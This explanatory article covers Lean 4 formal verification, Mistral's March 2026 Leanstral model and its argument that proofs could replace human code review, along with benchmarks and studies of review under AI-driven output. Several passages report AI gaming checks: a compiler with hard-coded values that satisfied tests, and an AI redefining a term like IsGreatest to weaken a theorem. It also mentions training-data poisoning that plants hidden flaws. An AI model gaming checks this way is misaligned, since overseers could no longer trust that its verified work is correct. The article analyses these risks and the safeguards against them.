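# Leanstral and formal proof as a replacement for human review of AI-generated code

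## What a machine-checked proof of a program is

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property for every input the statement covers. It starts from a specification, which states precisely in a formal language what the program must do. It usually also involves a proof assistant, software that checks proofs people write in full detail. According to Lean's introductory textbook, anyone verifying a system must first describe it in mathematical terms, and showing that it is correct then becomes a form of theorem proving.

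Lean 4 is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so one file can hold a program, statements about it and their proofs. Leonardo de Moura launched the Lean project at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the nonprofit Lean FRO now develops it. In March 2026 the French company Mistral AI released Leanstral, an open model that writes Lean proofs, and argued that machine-checked proofs could replace human review. Judging that argument requires knowing what a checked proof of a program establishes and what it assumes.

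### Reading, testing and proving

In most software teams, a second programmer reads a proposed change before it joins the shared code. This reviewer works out what the change is for, looks for mistakes and forgotten cases, and judges things that have no single right answer, such as whether the next person will understand the code or whether anybody should make the change at all. A reviewer doesn't need a formal statement of the goal, because a rough idea of it can be enough to notice that a program works as its programmer intended but does the wrong thing. But reviewers miss things. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of users.

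Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. It takes little effort and exercises the real program on a real machine, but a program can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes one 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10^19 of them, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years. Fuzzing tools automatically generate large numbers of inputs. They cover more of the possibilities and often find failures nobody had thought of, but they still test only a sample. De Moura calls testing and proof complementary, and says that testing gives a degree of confidence that is hard to quantify, while proof gives a guarantee.

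A proof can cover every possible input because it is based on the program's definition rather than its outputs. School algebra shows in the same way that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers. However, somebody has to write the specification and the proof, and the proof is about a mathematical object, which may or may not behave like the program on the machine.

### A function and a theorem in Lean 4

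The following Lean file defines a function that adds a number to itself, then proves that the result is always twice the input.

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by
  unfold double
  rw [Nat.two_mul]
```

The first line is an ordinary program that Lean can run. `Nat` is the type of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The function takes a natural number `n` and returns `n + n`, so `double 21` gives 42.

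The line that begins with `theorem` holds the specification. The part between the name `double_eq` and `:=` is the statement that `double n` equals `2 * n` for every natural number `n`, so this one line covers infinitely many cases.

The proof follows the word `by` and is written with tactics, which are commands that transform the goal still to be proved. De Moura (2026), in the talk *Lean*, compares tactics to moves in a game whose board is the current goal. The goal here is initially `double n = 2 * n`. The tactic `unfold double` replaces the function's name with its definition, which leaves `n + n = 2 * n`. The next tactic rewrites the right-hand side with a library theorem, `Nat.two_mul`, which states that `2 * n = n + n`. The goal is now `n + n = n + n`, and Lean closes it because the two sides are identical.

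The proof uses a library theorem because Lean defines multiplication by recursion, as repeated addition. Unfolding definitions alone does not settle the equation for an unknown `n`, so somebody once had to prove it by induction. When van der Ploeg (2019), in *proving a + a = 2\*, a*, asked a Lean forum how to prove this "shocking lemma", the regulars pointed to a library result about multiplication. For this reason, Lean proofs rarely start from nothing. Lean's community library, Mathlib, holds about 283,000 theorems, according to a 2026 count in *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, a set of course notes.

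The tactics are instructions for building a proof. The elaborator, the part of Lean that translates its convenient surface language into a much smaller core language, runs them and assembles a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole argument. Every expression in Lean has a type, as `3` has the type `Nat`. Propositions are types as well, and a proof of a proposition is an expression of that type. A person who prefers to skip the tactics can write the term directly:

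```lean
theorem double_eq' (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n :=
  (Nat.two_mul n).symm
```

`Nat.two_mul n` is a proof that `2 * n = n + n`, and `.symm` swaps the two sides of the equation. The tactics above produce a longer term for the same statement.

The kernel, the small part of Lean on which trust in the result rests, then checks the term. Its central operation is to work out the term's type and compare it with the type that the author declared. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, describes this in detail. In the second version of the theorem, the term has the type `n + n = 2 * n`, while the declared statement is `double n = 2 * n`. The kernel unfolds `double n` to `n + n`, finds that the two types now agree, and accepts the theorem. It can unfold `double` because it is a `def`, whose body stays open to inspection. As *theorem, lemma, example, and def*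 (2026) explains, the body of a `theorem` stays closed because all proofs of the same proposition count as equal and nothing later depends on which one the author found.

Now suppose the programmer had typed `n * n` by mistake. Tests on the inputs 0 and 2 would pass, because 0 and 4 are the right answers, but the proof would fail. After the two tactics, the goal would be `n * n = n + n`, which Lean would report as unsolved. No other tactics could prove it, because it is false for `n = 3`, where the left side is 9 and the right side is 6. If a faulty tactic submitted the old proof term anyway, the kernel would compare `n + n = 2 * n` with `n * n = 2 * n` and reject it. When Lean reports an unsolved goal, the programmer still has to work out whether the function is wrong, the statement is wrong, or both are right and the proof has not been found yet.

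A weak specification is more dangerous, because a wrong program can still pass the check. Suppose the theorem stated only that `double n` is at least as large as `n`. A version of `double` that squared its input would satisfy this for every natural number, so the kernel would accept a proof of it.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

The kernel checks a proof term the same way whether it came from a careful mathematician or from a language model that failed a thousand times before producing one that type-checks. Under this design, which logicians call the de Bruijn criterion, believing the result requires trusting only a small checker applied at the end, however complicated the search for the proof was. Tactics need not be trusted either, and according to Lean's reference manual, bugs in them do not threaten the soundness of the system. This design suits AI well because a model that is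 usually wrong can still be useful if a program reliably rejects its wrong answers.

A machine-checked proof can be trusted only if the checker is reliable. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of something false, and a soundness bug is a fault that lets it do so. Lean's own kernel was found to have such bugs in 2026. Lean's design limits this risk in two ways. The kernel is small, a few thousand lines by de Moura's description, so people can audit all of it. It is also replaceable, because Lean can export proof terms to a file that other programs check. Lean's guide to validating proofs lists several kernels that now come with the system: the official one, two verified kernels called con-leche and con-ron, and two independently developed checkers, lean4lean and nanoda. A public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, runs such checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first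 by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept.

Even when the kernel is sound, a reader can misunderstand what it has accepted. Lean lets users define new notation, so a malicious file could display a familiar statement that means something else. Tactics are also programs that can do anything on the computer that runs them. Lean's guide distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes a "challenge" file that contains the theorem statement without a proof. Comparator builds the submitted solution in a sandbox and confirms that its statement matches the challenge exactly, including every definition the statement uses. It then checks the proof with the configured kernels, and the guide advises using several that were written independently.

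So readers need to trust whoever wrote the formal statement, but not whoever wrote the proof. De Moura, in *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, calls the statement "the trust anchor" and argues that an AI's plain-language summary cannot replace it, because the summary can be wrong exactly where an error matters most.

### Axioms and `sorry`

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and ordinary work in Lean uses three standard ones. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one, and `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal. Users can add more, but Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. Lean's *Axioms* gives an extreme example, in which an axiom that asserts a falsehood allows a one-line proof that 2 = 5. The kernel correctly accepts that proof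 because the conclusion follows from the axiom.

The most common extra axiom comes from the placeholder `sorry`. Writers put it in place of a missing proof so that the rest of the file can compile, and Lean records it as an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. `double_eq` compiles with `sorry` as its proof, even for the squaring function. Lean prints a warning only for the theorem that contains the placeholder, and the editor still shows a check mark beside a finished theorem that relies on an unfinished one.

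The command `#print axioms double_eq` exposes gaps in a proof by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If the list contains only the standard three, the proof has no gaps. The list also reveals native evaluation, a shortcut in which compiled code does a long calculation and Lean accepts the result as an axiom. The proof then depends on the compiler as well as the kernel. Some projects make this check a rule. NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy*, for a Lean project called L4YAML, allows no `sorry` and no axioms beyond the standard three, and it requires every function to have a kernel-checked proof that it terminates.

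### From intention to running program

Between what a person wants and what a machine does there are several links, and a proof secures only part of the chain.

| Link | In the doubling example | What the proof does |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Someone wants numbers doubled | Nothing; only people can supply it |
| Specification | `double n = 2 * n` for every `n` | Assumes that it expresses the intention |
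| Model of the code | `n + n` on natural numbers | **Covers:** the model meets the specification. Assumes that the model matches the code that runs |
| Proof | The term built from the two tactics | Supplies the argument, which the checker inspects |
| Checker | Lean's kernel, with the permitted axioms | Assumes that it is sound |
| Compiler and runtime | Translation to C, then to machine code | Assumes that they preserve the program's meaning |
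| Machine | Processor, memory, operating system | Assumes that they work |

Turning an intention into a specification is usually harder than in the example, since few programs have a purpose that fits into one equation. One solution is to write a slow, obvious program and use it as the specification for a fast one. In his talk, de Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree. He then asked an AI for a version better suited to large trees, with a proof that both compute the same result. The AI returned 70 lines of code and proof, but a reader can learn what the new version computes from the original three lines.

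A specification also omits any property its writers didn't think to include. `double_eq` doesn't cover the function's running time or memory use. That omission is harmless here, but in cryptography it can hide a security flaw. De Moura imagines an encryption library that passes every test but whose running time varies with the bits of a secret key, which an attacker could measure. A proof that the library encrypts correctly would not catch this flaw. Catching it would take a proof of constant-time behaviour, which requires someone to state the timing requirement and use a model that includes timing.

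The match between model and code also needs checking. A natural number in Lean can be as large as memory allows, whereas many C and Rust programs store numbers in 64 bits. Unsigned 64-bit arithmetic in C wraps round when it overflows, so doubling 2^63 gives 0. The theorem about `double` is still true of the Lean function, but it doesn't cover the 64-bit version. Engineers can reduce the mismatch by generating the model from the source code, but they then rely on the translator. Aeneas, for example, translates a subset of Rust into Lean.

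Code written in Lean itself still has a gap, though a smaller one. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how the compiler receives a recursive function with its recursion intact, while the kernel receives a version rebuilt from more basic operations that are certain to terminate. The elaborator proves equations that connect the rebuilt version to the original definition. Lean also lets programmers substitute a faster implementation of a function at compile time, and the kernel does not check that the replacement behaves like the original. The compiler then emits C, which a C compiler turns into the executable.

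The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a proof's guarantee to hold for the running program. *Type Checking in Lean 4* distinguishes between believing a theorem about a program and believing that the executable behaves as the theorem describes. The first requires trusting Lean's logic, a kernel and the computer that ran the kernel. The second also requires trusting the compilers, any replaced functions and the machine that runs the program, including that no stray cosmic ray causes an error. A test covers far less of the input space than a proof, but it exercises the compiled code and the machine together, so it can reveal a compiler fault that a proof about the source would miss.

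Engineers have some choice over what goes into this base. SampCert, a library that adds calibrated random noise to data so that statistics do not reveal individuals, is backed by more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof and runs in an Amazon Web Services product. Lean's developers reported in a June 2026 talk that the deployed code bypasses the Lean compiler. The team wrote its own extractor to turn the verified Lean code into the version Amazon runs, so SampCert's users have to trust the extractor instead.

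## Mistral's March 2026 case for Leanstral

Mistral AI announced Leanstral on 16 March 2026 as a foundation for "trustworthy vibe-coding". In vibe coding, a person describes a program to an AI model and accepts the code it writes, often without reading it. The announcement, *Leanstral* (2026), proposes using formal proof to make this practice acceptable in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

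### The argument

Mistral makes its case in two short paragraphs, which contain three premises:

1. In frontier mathematics and mission-critical software, the time and expertise that people need to check AI output limit how fast the work can go.
2. Coding agents can carry out a task and also prove that their code meets a strict specification.
3. People who have such agents can state what they want instead of debugging logic that a machine generated.

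Mistral states the first premise, that human review is a "scaling bottleneck", as a present fact but gives no measurements to support it. The other two premises describe a future. Mistral writes "We envision" when it introduces agents that prove their own code, and calls the release the first major step toward that vision. In March it released Leanstral, added an agent mode for the model to its coding tool, Mistral Vibe, and offered free access through an API. It promised a technical report and a new benchmark. It did not claim that Leanstral had verified any software in use, or that any team had stopped reviewing code because of it.

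The conclusion also needs a premise that Mistral left out. Somebody has to check that the specification is right, so proof saves experts' time only if checking the specification takes them less time than reviewing the code. The specification must also cover what a reviewer would have looked for. Suppose a bank specifies that a transfer must never create or destroy money. An agent could prove that its code satisfies this even if the code paid the wrong customer. The kernel would accept the proof, but a reviewer who knew what the transfer was for might notice the mistake.

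### The model and its link to Lean

Leanstral has 119 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a language model. It uses only about 6.5 billion of them for each token, or piece of text, according to its documentation page, Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026). The announcement rounds this to 6 billion. This works because Leanstral is a mixture of experts, a network that contains many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few. The model card of its successor, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, lists 128 experts with four active per token. The computation for each token depends mainly on the active parameters, so Leanstral needs much less computation than its total size suggests, although the hardware still has to hold all 119 billion parameters.

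Mistral published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, including commercially. A company can therefore run the model on its own machines without sending its code to an outside provider. Mistral retired the original Leanstral from its own service on 30 June 2026 and replaced it with Leanstral 1.5.

The model works as an agent in a project folder. Mistral trained it to work with lean-lsp-mcp, a tool that connects AI agents to Lean's language server. The server gives code editors live information about a file, including errors, types and the goal that remains at each point in a proof. An agent can write a few tactics, read what is left to prove, and revise its approach. For example, if the tactic `unfold double` leaves the goal `n + n = 2 * n`, the agent can search the library for a theorem about multiplying by two.

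Mistral also ran Leanstral several times on each task and reports the results as pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. For many kinds of work, this measure overstates the model's usefulness. If a model produces 16 bridge designs and one is good, an engineer still has to find it, which takes the expert time that Mistral wants to save. Tests can choose among 16 programs, but each extra candidate adds a chance that a wrong program passes by luck.

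Proofs of a fixed statement avoid this problem, because the kernel rejects the failures and any proof it accepts is sufficient. Extra attempts only add to the computing bill. Mistral describes this as using Lean as "a perfect verifier", which is accurate if the kernel is sound and somebody has chosen the right statement in advance.

### FLTEval: scores and costs

Mistral tested Leanstral on FLTEval, a benchmark it built from pull requests (proposed changes to shared files) in a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. For each pull request, a model has to complete all the formal proofs and correctly define any new mathematical concepts. Mistral chose this material because most earlier tests used isolated competition problems, whereas proof engineers usually work inside a large body of existing definitions.

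| Model | Cost of the run | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,650 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $549 | 23.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $184 | 23.0 |
| Leanstral, 1 attempt | $18 | 21.9 |
| Leanstral, 2 attempts | $36 | 26.3 |
| Leanstral, 4 attempts | $72 | 29.3 |
| Leanstral, 8 attempts | $145 | 31.0 |
| Leanstral, 16 attempts | $290 | 31.9 |

Leanstral's advantage was its price. With two attempts per task, it scored higher than Sonnet for about a fifteenth of the cost. It also did well against larger open models. GLM5 scored about 16.6 and Kimi K2.5 about 20.1, while Qwen3.5 needed four attempts to reach 25.4. But Opus scored well above Leanstral at every number of attempts. Mistral points out that Opus cost 92 times as much, but that figure is based on a single Leanstral attempt, which scored 17.7 points lower than Opus. Opus cost just under six times as much as the Leanstral run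 with the best score.

The table also shows the limits of repeated attempts. Mistral writes that the score "continues to scale linearly" up to four attempts, but successive doublings of the number of attempts added only 4.4, 3.0, 1.7 and 0.9 points. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the expected score after k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 21.9%, two attempts would solve 39% of the tasks and sixteen would solve 98%. The actual scores, if they are percentages of tasks solved, were 26.3 and 31.9. Leanstral must therefore have solved some tasks fairly reliably and failed most of the others nearly every time. A checker makes it easy to keep trying, but more attempts help little on tasks that the model nearly always fails.

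Mistral designed the benchmark, sells competing models and ran all the models in its own agent, Mistral Vibe, without adapting it for the test. The choice of agent can greatly affect scores. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 of 100 software-verification tasks in Codex and 67 in OpenCode at the same effort setting. The Claude models might have scored differently in an agent built for them. Mistral also doesn't say whether any model's training data included the finished pull requests.

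Mistral made FLTEval public in July 2026 with *Leanstral 1.5* (Mistral AI, 2026), so other people can now rerun the test. That post gives 31.9 as the original model's score with eight attempts, but the March table gives 31.9 as its score with sixteen.

All the models in the table date from early 2026 or before, and the field has advanced a lot since. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days. FLTEval is now interesting mainly for what it measures and how it compares costs.

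### Scoring a definition

A benchmark can leave the scoring of proofs to the kernel, but definitions are harder. Lean checks that a definition makes sense as an expression of the declared type, and a wrong definition can pass that check:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 4 * k
```

This compiles, although it describes the multiples of 4. It even supports reasonable-looking theorems, such as that the sum of two "even" numbers is "even". Somebody would notice the mistake only if they tried to prove something that is true of even numbers but not of multiples of 4, such as that 6 is even. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns of the same problem with more complicated statements. Anyone can name one `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and a proof of it may have nothing to do with the real hypothesis.

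Mistral wrote that models in FLTEval must define new concepts correctly, but it did not explain in its March announcement or July post how the test checks this. It did disclose that it checked work during the training of Leanstral 1.5 with its own version of a tool called *SafeVerify*. This tool compares a target file, in which `sorry` can mark missing parts, with the file a model submits. Each theorem and definition in the target must reappear with the same name and type, and theorems and definitions may use only Lean's three standard axioms. A definition that is complete in the target must keep its content, but where the target has only a stub, the model may fill in anything of the right type.

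If FLTEval works the same way, the false `IsEven` would pass unless a theorem in the same pull request ruled it out. The score would then measure whether the surrounding theorems can be proved using a definition, which is useful evidence but doesn't establish that the definition is correct. A stricter benchmark could require a proof that the model's definition is equivalent to the one project members wrote.

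Such a comparison needs a known correct answer, and ordinary work doesn't come with one. A mathematician who asks for a definition of a new concept, or an engineer who asks for a formal definition of a valid transaction, has to read the result to check it. Repeated attempts don't help, because if sixteen definitions compile, someone has to read all sixteen.

### What `plus2_spec` proves

The announcement includes one worked theorem about a program. Mistral asked Leanstral to translate the definitions of a small teaching language into Lean. The definitions come from *Imp*, material for a 2010 Princeton course that uses the proof assistant Rocq. Mistral then gave the model some theorem statements in Rocq without their proofs, and Leanstral translated and proved them.

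The language has five commands: do nothing, assign a value to a variable, run two commands in order, choose with `if`, and repeat with `while`. Variables hold natural numbers, and a `state` records the value of every variable at one moment. Seven rules define a relation called `ceval`, where `ceval c before after` means that command `c`, started in the state `before`, finishes in the state `after`. Below are the example program and the theorem's statement, with longer variable names and without Leanstral's custom notation:

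```lean
def plus2 : com := .CAss "X" (.APlus (.AId "X") (.ANum 2))

theorem plus2_spec (before after : state) (n : Nat)
    (start : before "X" = n)
    (run : ceval plus2 before after) :
    after "X" = n + 2
```

The program is a single assignment that sets X to X + 2. The theorem's hypotheses are that X holds `n` at the start and that running the program from `before` ends in `after`. Its conclusion is that X then holds `n + 2`.

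Leanstral's proof works backwards from the second hypothesis. Of the seven rules, only the one for assignment could have produced this run. By that rule, `after` must be `before` with X set to the value of the expression X + 2. The proof then calculates that value, looks up X in the new state and uses the first hypothesis to replace the old value of X with `n`. The human proof in *Imp* takes the same backward step in a few words and finishes with a small lemma about updating a state.

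So the theorem covers every starting state and every natural number, which no set of tests could do. It is still a weak specification in two ways. First, it constrains only X, so a program that added 2 to X and set every other variable to zero would also satisfy it. Second, it assumes that the program finishes. *Imp* includes a program called `loop` that repeats forever and never reaches a final state. If `loop` replaced `plus2` in the theorem, the second hypothesis could never hold, so no case could contradict the theorem, and there would be a valid proof that a program that never finishes adds 2 to X.

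The real `plus2` finishes and leaves the other variables unchanged. Two more short theorems could prove this, but someone has to think to ask for them. A reviewer would hardly need them, since the program takes only a second to read, less time than its specification.

The translation also needs a human check. Leanstral named variables with strings such as `"X"`, whereas *Imp* uses numbered identifiers. The change looks harmless, but the kernel cannot confirm this because it checks only the Lean definitions, not the Rocq originals. A mistake in one of the seven rules would make the theorems true of a slightly different language. The example stops at these definitions, so it involves no compiler or running program, and its numbers have no upper limit.

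The example does illustrate the division of labour in Mistral's third premise, in which people state what they want and the model supplies the proof. But the people in this example wrote a course on formal proof, and they stated what they wanted in a formal language. Someone would still have to translate an ordinary customer's request into such a language.

### From a mathematics repository to code review

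FLTEval gives some support to the second premise. To finish proofs in somebody else's repository, a model has to work with definitions spread over many files, as it would when verifying software. In that respect the benchmark is a better guide to software verification than competition problems are. But mathematicians in such a project build on structures already in Mathlib, while people who verify a compiler or a network protocol usually have to create their own.

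In *VeriSoftBench*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using 500 theorems from 23 Lean repositories about compilers, programming languages, cryptographic circuits and similar subjects. The average theorem depends directly or indirectly on about 38 definitions and lemmas from other files in its project, while theorems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, depend on none. The team gave each model eight samples per task and let the general-purpose models repair failed proofs using Lean's error messages. With access to as much of the repository as would fit, Gemini 3 Pro proved 34.8% of the theorems. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained specifically to write Lean proofs, proved 5.2%.

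These results suggest that a high score in mathematics is weak evidence of skill at software proofs. But Xin and colleagues could not tell whether unfamiliar definitions, long chains of dependencies or too few attempts caused the specialist's poor result, and they didn't test Leanstral. Gemini 3 Pro also did worse in the largest repositories, proving 10.9% of the theorems in the top two and 43.7% in the 21 smaller ones.

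In October 2026, Lwin reported that Claude Code with a newer model, Opus 5, solved all 100 tasks in a subset of this benchmark without any special proof tools. The subset is easier than the full set because the models can see the statements of earlier lemmas in the same file. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 65% of it, but only 41% when Xin's team removed those statements. Even so, the rise from 65% to 100% in less than a year makes it hard to argue that AI can't prove theorems about software, so the case for replacing review has to be decided on other grounds.

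Neither benchmark tests the most important step, deciding what to prove, because both give the model a theorem that somebody has already stated. A developer who proposes a change to a web shop rarely has such a theorem. A reviewer first asks whether the change does what the customer asked, whether it affects another team, and whether the shop needs it. FLTEval scores do not measure how many of those questions a proof could answer, and Mistral did not run an experiment comparing proofs with reviewers.

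Mathematicians who already have machine-checked proofs haven't given up review either. According to *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark built from Mathlib's review history, reviewers still have to decide whether a pull request that builds suits a library that people have to maintain. *ProofJudge* (2026) describes a contributor who submitted a correct proof that reconstructed something Mathlib already contained. The version that entered the library replaced it with one line. The kernel accepted the longer proof, but maintainers would have had to maintain the extra code. As Mistral describes it, FLTEval gives no credit for avoiding such duplication, so a model could score well with work that the project's maintainers would send back.

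### De Moura's case from the side of Lean

About two weeks before the announcement, Leonardo de Moura argued for much the same shift in his essay on who verifies AI-written software. He notes that Google and Microsoft both attributed 25–30% of their new code to AI, and that programmers stop reading carefully once the output is good enough most of the time. He adds a security argument that Mistral doesn't make. An attacker who tampers with a model's training data could plant subtle flaws in everything the model writes. Reviewers are poor at finding deliberately hidden flaws, but a specification defines correct behaviour independently of the model that wrote the code.

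De Moura also expects more of people than Mistral does, which promises that they can simply say what they want. Writing code by hand used to slow programmers down and make them think about design. He wants to restore that effort by having engineers define precisely what a program must do before an AI writes it, which would make specification the main work of engineering.

De Moura's strongest claim is "A proof cannot be gamed." He contrasts proofs with tests, using the example of a C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks. The compiler could build Linux-scale software, but according to de Moura it contained hard-coded values that satisfied the test suite and would not work in general. A program can pass any fixed set of tests by treating the tested inputs as special cases, but a theorem about all inputs rules this out.

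That is right once the statement and everything it refers to are fixed. An AI that controls the file can change those instead. Lwin gives the example of `IsGreatest`, Mathlib's term for the largest element of a set, which must belong to the set and be at least as large as every other member. If a submitted file redefines the term to require only that the element belong to the set, the theorem looks unchanged but becomes much easier to prove. Lwin's system rejects such redefinitions and uses a separate AI session to inspect each finished proof for weakened statements. So proofs can resist gaming only with safeguards like these or a tool such as comparator.

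De Moura also argues that proving exposes hidden assumptions, because a wrong assumption leads to a step that nobody can prove. This is true when the assumption is about the code. If a programmer assumes that a list is never empty but the theorem covers all lists, the proof fails on the empty list. But proving doesn't expose an assumption that is written into the theorem as a hypothesis. `plus2_spec` assumes that the program finishes, which makes the proof easier, and Lean doesn't warn that this excludes programs that hang. Only a reader who checks what the hypotheses exclude will find the gap.

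The essay's other central claim is that writing a specification, though not always easy, "is easier than writing the optimized implementation". This is convincing when a fast program has a simple equivalent, as with the three-line tree function in de Moura's talk. He also cites an AI-made Lean version of the compression library zlib as evidence that the approach can work for production software.

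Much of the code that programmers review has no such simpler equivalent. A function that decides which customers get a refund is mostly a list of business rules, and a plain program that states those rules is already the implementation, so a proof would only show that the program equals itself. The comparison with writing code also doesn't fit Mistral's argument, in which AI writes the code. That argument depends on whether people can write and check a specification in less time than they need to review the code, and De Moura gives no figures on that. He acknowledges that for a medical device or a voting system, deciding what "correct" means involves values, and that a formal specification only makes the decision visible.

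Mistral and de Moura both have something to gain. Mistral sells models, and it kept Leanstral's API free for a limited period to collect feedback and usage data for its next models. De Moura created Lean, lists Mistral among the companies that build on it, and closes his essay with an appeal to support the organization that maintains Lean. He also writes that his mission would still succeed if something better than Lean came along.

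Mistral's and de Moura's interests lead them to different views of what is holding verified software back. Mistral offers a specialized model to make proofs cheap. De Moura points out that a general-purpose Claude model produced the zlib proofs with no special training, and concludes that the remaining obstacle is the platform, meaning Lean's feedback, automation and libraries. The FLTEval table fits both accounts, since a general-purpose model had the best score and the specialized model had the lowest price.

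Lean proofs also need maintenance. De Moura criticizes rival tools because proofs that depend on their automatic solvers often break when the solver changes. Yet Mistral's other case study begins with a Lean file that stopped compiling under a new release of Lean because a rewriting tactic could no longer unfold a type defined as `List Bool`. Leanstral reproduced the failure and proposed replacing `def` with `abbrev`, which lets Lean treat the new name and the original type as the same. The repair was useful, but a team that relies on proofs has a second body of code to debug and maintain, whether people or models do the work.

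## Code review when AI doubles the output

Mistral's first premise is that human review limits how fast work with AI can go, but it gave no measurements to support this. The most detailed evidence comes from a company that ordered its programmers to double their output, which put its reviewers under the kind of pressure Mistral describes.

### One company's target

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) examines what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

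The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's share of the increase, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they first used an AI tool, and compared that change with colleagues' output in the same months. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everybody at once, such as a holiday or the target itself. By this estimate, using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it AI caused. The estimate of 1.5 is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI.

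They don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers could not measure how useful the added code was.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed as follows:

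| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number that received a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds, about in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so about nine times as many pull requests went without one. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found no problems or just a quick click, and the records don't show which.

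Review also took longer. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret this as a backlog of work for reviewers, though AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways the data didn't capture.

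The 90th-percentile completion time for merged pull requests rose to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell. For those with a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The company recovered its speed by sending a smaller share of changes through careful review, and late in the period it began approving some automatically.

Mistral's premise is therefore only partly right for this company. People could not carefully review code as fast as AI-assisted developers produced it, but this did not limit output because the company let much of its code bypass careful human review. A maker of medical devices or aircraft software might not have that choice, and He and colleagues have no data on such firms.

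Human review also does not always decline as AI use grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers open-source AI projects at 224 organizations, reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI throughout the study period, much as they had in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

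### Reverts as evidence of quality

He and colleagues found that reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests than before. Reverts also did not rise as a share of a developer's work after the developer adopted AI. If lighter review had let much more faulty code through, reverts should have become more common.

The researchers also checked whether AI-written pull requests led to more repairs. In the seven days after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. People who used AI were busier in general, with no clear excess of repair work.

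These results are good evidence against a sudden wave of obvious failures. If a change stops every customer from logging in, somebody will probably undo it the same day, and the revert will appear in the records. A fault that nobody notices doesn't get reverted. Heartbleed would have counted as a success for most of the two years it went undetected. Teams also fix many faults with a further change instead of a revert, especially when newer code already depends on the faulty part. They rarely revert a change merely because it makes the code harder to understand.

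The share of reverts can also fall while their number rises. In the model that He and colleagues fitted, each developer at the usage level of April 2026 produces 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, so the share of reverts falls by about a fifth. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old defects or new ones.

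Reverts may also have stayed low because the reviews that disappeared had not been catching many serious defects. The revert rate cannot show whether this is true, because it does not measure the other things reviewers do.

### Between writing code and releasing it

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how AI tools affect the output of finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but only 30% more releases of finished software.

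Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, including review. Their own figures for each stage suggest that review explains only part of it:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% |
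| Releases | +10% | +20% |

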